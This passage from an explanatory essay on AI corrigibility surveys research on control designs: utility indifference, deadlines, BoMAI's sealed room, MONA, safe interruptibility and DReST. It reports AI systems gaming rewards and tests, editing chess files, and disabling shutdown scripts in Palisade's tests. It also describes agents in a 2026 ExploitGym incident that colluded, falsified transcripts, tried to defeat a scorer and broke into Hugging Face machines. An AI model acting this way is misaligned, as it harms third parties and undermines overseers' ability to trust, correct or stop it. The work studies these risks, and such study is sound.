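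Nayebi proved that his agent is corrigible when it makes a single decision. He extended the result to agents that act over many rounds and have learned the five functions imperfectly, but this second theorem can apply only to agents that value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The theorem requires certain safety margins to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor and the weight on the task is scaled by the task's maximum value. One of these margins can't exceed the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9.

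Small errors also become a serious problem over several rounds. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of failure includes the size of the errors multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. If γ is 0.1 and the agent acts for ten rounds, this factor is about 1.1 billion. The theorem would then guarantee almost nothing unless the agent had learned its functions more accurately than any current training method can ensure. A real agent might still behave well, but the proof gives little reason to expect it.

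Nayebi also considered what happens if an attacker changes the agent. He proved that no program can examine every possible agent and environment and always determine whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can do that. To test whether a program stops, one could build an agent that does something forbidden if and only if it does, then check whether the agent is safe. It is feasible, however, to check an agent over a fixed number of steps. Designers could use such checks on an AI that had redesigned itself, though passing one would not show what the AI would do after those steps.

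Hibbard's bribe could get past several of these safeguards. The offer might be truthful and leave the off-switch alone, and the AI would wait for a human's approval before carrying it out. But the approver might be the engineer who stood to gain from it. The AI would then refrain only if its fourth function counted the bribe's effects as hard to reverse.

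## Can a time limit and a sealed room do the same work?

Utility indifference lowers the value of successful interference to equal the value of failure. A deadline can have the same effect without any compensation term. If an agent cares only about what happens before the deadline, and its actions can't affect the outside world until afterwards, control of the outside world comes too late to help it.

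### Hibbard's two rules

Hibbard proposed two rules to deal with the bribe in his own story. The first makes the agent's utility zero after a fixed end date:

u′(h′) = 0 whenever |h′| > future

Here h′ is the simulated history, |h′| is its length in time steps, and "future" is the last step that counts. Under the second rule, nobody looks at the simulation until it reaches that step. If the agent writes a bribe into the history, the users will still find it, but nothing they do then can raise u′. For the bridge AI, a bribe would score 0.58 whether or not it succeeded, so it does better to keep designing and score 0.60.

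The time limit and the sealed room are both necessary. If the users watched the simulation as it ran, they could accept the bribe and edit the bridge before the end date. If they waited but the agent's utility continued past the end date, they could accept the bribe then and restart the simulation with a perfect bridge in it.

Hibbard's users run many simulations, and he noted that if two ran at once, the users could carry influence from one to the other. He saw no reason for an agent in one simulation to care about a later one. He had also proved, under certain assumptions, that such an agent wouldn't change its own utility function, so it wouldn't give itself goals beyond the end date. But he called these issues subtle and did not claim to have fully resolved them.

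The deadline also makes the simulation a less accurate test. An agent has no reason to prepare for anything after its deadline, so towards the end it will behave differently from a real agent that has no deadline. Hibbard advised designers to set the deadline after the period they want to study.

### An agent in a locked room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) used a deadline for an agent that works for a real person instead of in a simulation. They called the agent Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), "boxed" because it runs in a sealed room and "myopic" because its goals concern only the near future.

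BoMAI works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At every step, it displays a short text on a screen, and an operator in the room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. While the room's only door is closed, no information can get out. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it and the door locks again.

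The operator is there to set BoMAI's rewards when the work, such as a research plan, takes a person to judge, not to make BoMAI safer. A program could set the rewards for simple tasks.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the work, describes how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, from the inside out, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, a second concrete box, and a cage that blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room. Cohen and colleagues considered this much less dangerous for the operator than working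 in a coal mine. They thought a large company could afford the room, and that the hardest leak to stop would be vibrations travelling through whatever holds up the glass box.

BoMAI assigns probabilities to a huge number of possible world-models and updates them as it gets evidence. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with that alone. Sometimes it lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode, more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of handing an episode to the mentor falls to zero. The proof assumes that BoMAI initially gives nonzero probability to the true world-model and to the mentor's actual way of choosing actions.

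### Why outside power is useless to it

BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its total reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all its rewards for that episode.

Suppose an episode has ten steps, and BoMAI expects a reward of 0.6 at each step for honest work, for a total of 6. After four steps, it could persuade the operator to go out and seize control of the reward system. This would reduce its reward for the episode to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, because it would receive no reward for the remaining steps. An agent that also cared about the next episode might think this worthwhile. If the operator could guarantee it a reward of 1 at every step of the next episode, its total reward over the two episodes would be 2.4 + 10 = 12.4, compared with 12 for honest work. BoMAI could instead ask the operator to act after the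 tenth step, but it would gain nothing by asking.

Hibbard's users read nothing until the agent's utility has stopped, but BoMAI's operator reads every message while there are still rewards to give, so BoMAI has a reason to produce convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues thought people could deal with this by trial and error, because an agent with no outside ambitions would leave them free to discover its mistakes. For example, an operator who found a flaw in one proposal could ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next. In the 2021 version, they suggest putting two such agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early.

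Cohen and colleagues were more concerned about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They replied that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could make the threat harmless by doing nothing after leaving. This reply is reasonable if the operator recognises the threat. But an operator who does nothing can't use BoMAI's answers, and one who uses them might unknowingly carry out a harmful plan.

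### The reward is also a number in a computer

The argument that outside power is useless describes BoMAI's real situation, but BoMAI is safe only if it also believes this. Cohen and colleagues found a way it might not. They pointed out that when the door opens, the rewards are only "set in silicon", so they could still be changed.

BoMAI could theorize that its reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit all the evidence. But the second gives BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that changes the stored number after the episode ends. This is the same ambiguity as the one between the recorded and abstract scores of a simulated bridge.

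Suppose trying the trick would reduce the reward BoMAI earns from its work from 6 to 5.8, but has a 0.3 probability of changing its total reward to the maximum of 10. According to the first theory, trying it is worth 5.8, so BoMAI works honestly instead. According to the second, it is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5.8 = 7.06, so BoMAI tries it.

An agent that averaged over its theories would be dangerous even if it slightly favoured the first. If it gave them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, it would value the trick at about 6.42. BoMAI uses only the more probable theory, so here it would work honestly, but it would act entirely on the second theory if that one were even slightly more probable. The designers therefore need the first theory to become the more probable one and remain so.

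Cohen and colleagues drew a general lesson from this problem. A causal diagram may show that an agent has nothing to gain from the outside world, but that doesn't establish that the agent will behave accordingly.

### Making outside events expensive to model

The remedy is to make BoMAI favour world-models that use little memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program that reads BoMAI's actions and outputs the resulting observations and rewards. The program's memory is limited during an episode. Between episodes, it can use any amount of memory but can't output rewards.

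If the reward is what the operator types, the program can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and wait until afterwards to work out what happened there. But if the reward is what the memory will eventually contain, the program must predict what the operator will do after leaving before it can write the reward, so it has to fit a model of some of the outside world into its limited memory.

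BoMAI multiplies a model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory the model can use during an episode, much as AIXI halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. When two models fit the evidence equally well, further evidence of the same kind won't close the gap between their weights. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues also counted the program's internal states, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one unit of memory.

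They called a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. Their safety result rests on the space-requirements assumption, which holds that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model. The eventual-benignity theorem follows in three steps:

1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires.
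2. With a severe enough memory penalty, BoMAI will probably stop choosing models that use more memory than the true one.
3. By the assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than that, so the models BoMAI continues to choose are benign.

More precisely, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

The assumption is plausible, since describing a room and the world outside it should take more memory than describing the room alone. But a model might save memory by being slightly less accurate about the room and use that memory to describe the outside world. Under the assumption, this can't happen once models are accurate enough, but Cohen and colleagues did not prove the assumption.

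They offered some preliminary evidence from ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest of the neural networks that performed better than average, measuring size by the widest hidden layer. The widths ranged from 8 units, for a pendulum described by 3 numbers, to 1,600, for a walking robot described by 24. This is weak support, because another walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed only 400 units, and because the networks were trained to perform the tasks rather than to predict them. Cohen and colleagues didn't claim to have settled the question. They suggested comparing an environment with a larger one that completely contains it, which would be much closer to a room and the world around it.

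### Before the guarantee begins

The word "asymptotically" in the 2019 title means that the safety result concerns the long run. Under the theorem, BoMAI will probably reach some episode after which all its chosen models are benign. The theorem doesn't identify that episode, and the operators would have no obvious way to tell when BoMAI had reached it.

A heavier memory penalty (a smaller β) makes the eventual result more certain but may also delay it. Suppose the true model needs 100 more units of memory than the simplest model. If β is 0.5, the penalty alone reduces the true model's starting weight to about 10<sup>−30</sup> of the simplest model's. If β is 0.1, the ratio falls to 10<sup>−100</sup>, so BoMAI needs far more evidence before the true model outweighs the simplest one.

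Cohen and colleagues gave only an informal argument about the early episodes, which they admitted was hand-waving. They argued that the mentor can quickly teach BoMAI that it earns nothing more when the door opens early. Because BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there.

What BoMAI learns about the door would discourage it from sending the operator out early, but it wouldn't settle whether the reward is the typed number or the stored one, because both theories predict that an early exit means zeros for the remaining steps. The argument is also weaker for a system that starts with a lot of human text, because it may know a lot about people and computers before its first episode.

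Nobody can test any of this by running BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues called it "wildly intractable" and hoped that practical systems would one day borrow its design, much as AlphaZero came after minimax, an older theoretical method for choosing moves in games.

### What each method needs

A time limit and utility indifference can both make successful interference worth no more than failure, but they depend on different things:

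| | Time limit and sealed room | Utility indifference |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's world-model | Must treat rewards as final when the episode ends | Can be wrong if designers use the agent's own expectations to calculate the compensation |
| Security | Nothing the agent does may affect the outside world and return before the deadline | The agent must be unable to tamper with the compensation |
| What designers have to name | The end of the episode | Each event that the agent could gain by causing |

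The last row shows an important advantage of the time limit. If designers use indifference and forget that an engineer might load a world with weaker gravity, the bridge AI can exploit that omission. With a time limit, they don't have to think of this in advance, because no engineer can respond to the AI until its score is final. The same applies to a second computer, which would arrive after the AI had finished, so an attempt to get one would be worth 0.58.

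With a time limit and a sealed room, nobody can safely step in during the run. Engineers who noticed an error in the simulated physics would have to wait until the run ended to fix it, whereas an indifferent AI could continue with the corrected physics. A short deadline also rules out projects that need months of feedback from the real world. Neither method gives an agent any reason to prevent harm outside, so a BoMAI that foresaw an accident after the episode would gain nothing by mentioning it unless the operator rewarded such warnings.

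### Training language models to look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a more practical form of short-sightedness in *MONA*. They tried to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were particularly concerned with hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence.

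In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, leaves out the later rewards. Instead, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the agent maximises:

r<sub>MONA</sub> = r<sup>I</sup> + r<sup>A</sup>

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as making the agent indifferent to its own future results. They proved that it has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it does have one to manipulate the current approval.

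MONA removes this incentive without a sealed room. An action can affect the outside world immediately, but the training gives the agent no credit for any later reward that results.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing code:** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. This pattern appeared in experiments with ten random seeds.
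- **Judging loans:** The same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time, but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
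- **Moving blocks:** An agent on a grid earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first block. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both blocks, but an agent trained with MONA pushed in only one.

The moving-blocks experiment, based on a toy problem of Armstrong's, is the one that most resembles tampering with a simulation. For example, if an honest delivery takes 10 steps and the trick of blocking the camera takes 40, the honest delivery earns 0.90 and the trick earns 1.60. Blocking the camera brings a reward only later, so an agent that counts just the next reward and the overseer's approval has no reason to do it.

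The loan experiment shows how little a monitor may reveal. Both versions of the model kept their penalties for mentioning nationality below 0.002 out of 1. However, the monitor may not have caused the model to hide nationality, because the model still hid it in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it. They thought the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training.

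MONA stopped working when the approval depended on what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model complete each loan decision, then used the result as the approval for the summary. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decisions. It still maximised only one step's reward, but later events determined that reward, as they do in BoMAI's theory about the stored number.

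Using a simulator to determine the approval has a similar drawback. The agent can learn multi-step tricks that work in the simulator, so designers lose most of the benefit of MONA. But the agent has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out.

Short-sighted training reduces performance, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant plan that looks like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for current systems, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them. They expected that more capable systems might need it, along with other safeguards.

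MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and printed the right answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for people to judge. If the bridge AI submitted a whole design file in one step, the file could contain Hibbard's bribe, and an engineer who liked the offer could give the file a high approval score straight away.

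The experiments with language models had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about long projects. Training a model one step at a time also doesn't guarantee that it will think only one step ahead. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned the value of short-sighted training because a model may learn to pursue goals of its own while it works. Farquhar and colleagues accepted that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training, and that a model with a lasting character might pursue multi-step hacks for other reasons.

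## What have experiments and incidents with AI systems shown?

AI systems have sometimes gone outside a task to get a better result in it. How closely such a case resembles the bridge AI's bribe depends on what the system acts on:

| What the system acts on | In a chess game | In the bridge simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The task, within its rules | Sacrifices a queen to win | Submits a bizarre but valid design |
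| The machine that runs the task | Edits the file that stores the position | Overwrites the simulation's memory |
| The wider world | Persuades an official to change the result | Bribes an engineer to overwrite the memory |

Strange behaviour within the rules is no evidence that a system will seek control of the real world. In the MONA experiments, for example, a language model wrote very easy tests for its own programs, but it did only what the task allowed, so the other two rows are more relevant here.

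### Editing the chessboard

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, 2025) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Language models played chess against Stockfish, a program much too strong for them, which gave them a reason to interfere with the machine running the game. They could also run commands on the computer that stored the game.

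Some of the models tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that these models edited the game position or other files in a substantial fraction of trials, although nobody had suggested it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried such workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

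Editing the file changes the recorded position but not the abstract game, because no legal moves led to the new position. The reasoning models therefore didn't act like agents that value the abstract game. They may not have valued the recorded position either, since they had been asked to win and may have treated editing the file as an acceptable way to do so. They also stayed on the computer that ran the game, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have tried to influence people or other machines.

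Newer models still game specifications, meaning they satisfy the literal terms of a task in a way its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers models from all the leading AI companies. The models did this substantially more often after reinforcement learning had trained them to reason, and more often when they put more effort into reasoning. Standard countermeasures applied after training didn't eliminate the behavior.

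However, most of the test environments had at least one model that rarely exploited them, so being able to do the task doesn't make the behaviour inevitable. The study couldn't determine how much of the behaviour came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that training produces.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 extended well beyond the machine running the task. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

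Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report on the incident that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

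The trouble began with some ExploitGym tasks that nobody could complete, because the specified weakness gives an attacker no way to reach the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag without using the specified weakness. As METR understood it, they could then have submitted the flag and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed a scorer would examine their transcript and fail them for obtaining the flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

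The agents tried to replace the programs they were attacking with easier ones, much as the bridge AI might persuade an engineer to load a world with weaker gravity. They also tried to falsify their transcripts and tamper with the scoring. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, but all those it found were small tests. METR saw no sign that the agents had found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period it investigated. A large group of agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and had probably not submitted their work.

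### What the agents were looking for

The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when most joined. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
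| Solutions, or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI's report emphasizes solutions more, and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding them online. The two motives are hard to separate because the record of an old run could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring. METR thought the scorer mattered more because many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

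The counts are rough. The investigators relied mainly on classifications by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and didn't have time to check them in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They also couldn't run the research model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

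On either account, the agents had no particular interest in harming Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the incident, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents generally understood that the attack wasn't part of their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical concerns only occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent declined to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. Hibbard's bribe would require the same kind of step. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of those agents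 did so.

### How well the incident fits the argument

The attack resembles the bridge AI's behaviour in that the agents sought access to real computers to get a better score. Nobody had given them the goal of controlling Hugging Face, and most would have had no use for its machines if their tasks had been easy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. A forged result would have raised an agent's score without showing that it could exploit the specified weakness, just as an edited memory raises the bridge AI's score without producing a better design.

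At least one agent also weighed the odds much as the bridge AI does. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer that could help only if the flag it already had was wrong. It estimated the chance of this at less than 5% and thought the experiment might have more than a 20% chance of ruining its submission, so it abandoned the experiment.

However, other agents deliberately took risks that would be irrational for an agent maximising its own score. Some damaged or ended their own runs to get information for the rest. Agents that had seen the flag too early called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail them for it. Some agents looked for others that were poisoned or had little time left, and pressured them to volunteer for these experiments. A poisoned agent had little to lose by volunteering, but it couldn't benefit from results that would arrive after it had stopped.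 One agent gave up a very large remaining budget after reasoning that its own utility might already be close to zero.

These agents might have been maximising something broader, such as the group's total score, or following a habit of cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread from there to unofficial channels. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, and an agent's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

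The setting also differed from a simulated-world design. The agents' task was to hack real software, so breaking into another computer was close to what they had been asked to do. Nobody had given them a utility function over the states of a simulation. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, looking only for something interesting.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to reward hacking that training had reinforced. In its example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it exactly. Training rewarded the copy, which made the model more likely to do something similar again.

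Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings until it gained control of the machine, then changed the time directly. Training rewarded cases like this too. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common in one run that contributed to the research model.

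The agents may have kept looking for unintended tools because this had worked in training, even if they never compared the expected utility of attacking Hugging Face with that of leaving it alone. That would help explain why so many joined the attack without a definite plan.

The effect of instructions also suggests that the agents had no fixed desire for control. When OpenAI ran preliminary experiments using the instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its programming product, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The instructions encourage models to stay within bounds, so a model that follows them has a slightly different task. But an agent that cared only about its score might also behave better under these conditions because it expected the scorer to penalise misconduct.

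Reward hacking and instrumental incentives are compatible explanations. If training repeatedly rewards a system for taking control of a machine, the system may learn that control is useful in general. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join the others as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. This pattern fits both a planner that turns to outside options only after exhausting the ordinary ones and a system that tries one learned trick after another.

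The incident shows that AI systems can attack real computers for the sake of a test score without anyone telling them to, so the step from a narrow goal to real-world interference is harder to dismiss as purely theoretical. It is much weaker evidence about an agent whose goal is confined to a simulation, because nobody knows what goals these models had, or whether they had stable goals at all.

The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. According to METR, Anthropic had also described agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, including what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

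### Learning from interruptions

If training can teach a system to seek control, it might also teach a system not to care about certain events. Early work concerned robots that people sometimes need to interrupt. Suppose a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, a person makes the robot turn back before it reaches the boxes, so it earns nothing. If it rains half the time, going outside earns 0.5 on average. The robot may therefore learn to stay inside, even on dry days, although its operators want it to fetch boxes whenever they don't interrupt it.

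In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong showed that this depends on how the robot learns. A method called Sarsa estimates value from the action the robot actually takes next, so each forced return lowers its estimate for going outside, which settles at 0.5. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action instead, so its estimate for carrying on remains 1. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and showed how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible too. One condition is that the interruptions must leave the robot enough chances to learn the task.

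*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that the method makes the agent take a particular action and doesn't include a state in which the agent has shut down. The proof also treats the interruption as a change in the robot's own actions. If a person moves the robot somewhere else, the interruption also changes its surroundings, and the robot may lose reward while it returns.

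In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison moved the interrupted agent into a virtual world. When a person presses a button to take control of the robot's body, the learning program starts receiving simulated observations and rewards, as if it were still working normally. Afterwards, the system brings the robot back before returning the program to the real world, so the program never experiences the interruption.

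Riedl and Harrison tested the idea in a small grid where the agent earned reward for staying in a blue cell. In one test, they left out the step that restores the robot's position, so the agent lost reward each time it had to travel back. It never learned to disable the button during 10,000 trials with 50 presses each. But its total reward fell to 9,758, and they warned that an agent could learn from such losses that disabling the button would increase its reward.

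In another version of the experiment, Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and set the reward outside the blue cell to 0, and the agent learned to disable the button every time. During an interruption, the agent receives simulated reward as if it were still in the blue cell, although its body is elsewhere. Q-learning passes some of that reward to neighbouring cells, which affects what the agent learns about real places, so Riedl and Harrison had to keep the button far enough from the blue cell.

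The virtual world serves the opposite purpose here from its purpose in a simulated-world design. The robot's goal is in our world, and the simulation hides what people do to it. If the robot cared about how many real boxes it moved, it would have a reason to disable the button once it worked out what the button did. It would lose nothing by entering the virtual world if it cared only about the rewards it received. Valuing the record would therefore make this robot easier to interrupt, although it makes the bridge AI want to interfere.

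### An agent that doesn't care how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing an agent's reason to resist shutdown more directly, by giving it preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, the bridge AI would prefer a good bridge after three hours to a bad one after the same time, but would have no preference between running for three hours and running for eight.

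Lacking a preference in this sense is different from the indifference that a compensation term creates. If the compensation makes both run lengths worth 0.60 to the AI, and an eight-hour run offers an extra 0.01, the AI has a reason to keep itself running. Thornley's agent would still lack a preference after a small improvement to one option. Many people have such gaps in their preferences. Someone who can't choose between two very different careers usually won't be swayed by an extra £10 a year.

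In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built on Thornley's work by training agents to behave in this way. The agents move around a grid for a limited number of steps, and their actions can change how long the episode lasts. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and usefulness, which is how well the agent does the task.

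The training uses a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories. It pays the agent less for a length that it has already chosen in the same series of episodes. In a simplified version, each repeat multiplies the reward for that length by 0.9. Suppose the agent does the task perfectly, so that each episode would earn 1 without the discount, and it plays ten episodes. If it always chooses the longer one, it gets:

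1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ ≈ 6.5

If the agent tosses a fair coin each time to choose between a short and a long episode, it can expect a reward of about 8.0, which is more than it would get by always trying to stay on. The reward also depends on how the agent's work compares with the best possible work in an episode of that length, so a long episode doesn't earn more just because it leaves more time.

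Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained with DReST came close to the highest possible neutrality and usefulness in their grids. They used deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, so designers don't have to write a utility function by hand. They concluded that DReST could be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

A grid is very different from the situation of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. An agent that randomises in a familiar grid may not stay neutral in a new setting, or when it can extend its run by stealing computing time. The length of a run is also easy to identify in a grid, but a language model can stop while a copy or a helper program continues its work, and designers would have to decide whether this counts as a longer run.

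A perfectly neutral bridge AI would have no reason to stop engineers from ending the run early, but it could still benefit from a bribe or a second computer. A successful bribe could give it a perfect bridge in a run of exactly the same length, and it would prefer that to scoring 0.60 honestly. A second computer could help it find a better design in the time available.

### Language models that interfere with a shutdown

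The large language models in published tests of shutdown resistance have had no such training. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple computer tasks and told them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. The models could edit the program that carried out the shutdown. Some changed or disabled it so that they could keep working, and some did so even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown.

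The work was later published as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). A model with the goal of finishing its task has the same reason to disable an off switch as the chess program in the earlier example. Disabling the switch would also be a familiar form of specification gaming, since it removes an obstacle to completing the task.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) raised another possibility in the post *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* If a model is ordered to complete every task and also learns that the computer is about to shut down, it may be unclear which takes priority. The model might then treat the shutdown as a technical fault to fix. An explicit order to allow the shutdown makes this less plausible, but that order still conflicts with the instruction to finish the work.

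Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the test. If a model stops interfering when the instructions clearly rank the shutdown above the task, it was probably confused about what people wanted. If it interferes only while work remains, it is probably trying to finish the task. Interfering after all the work is done would be better evidence that the model values continuing to run for some other reason. None of these results would show that a model is indifferent to shutdown, since an obedient model could prefer to continue and still follow a clear order to stop.
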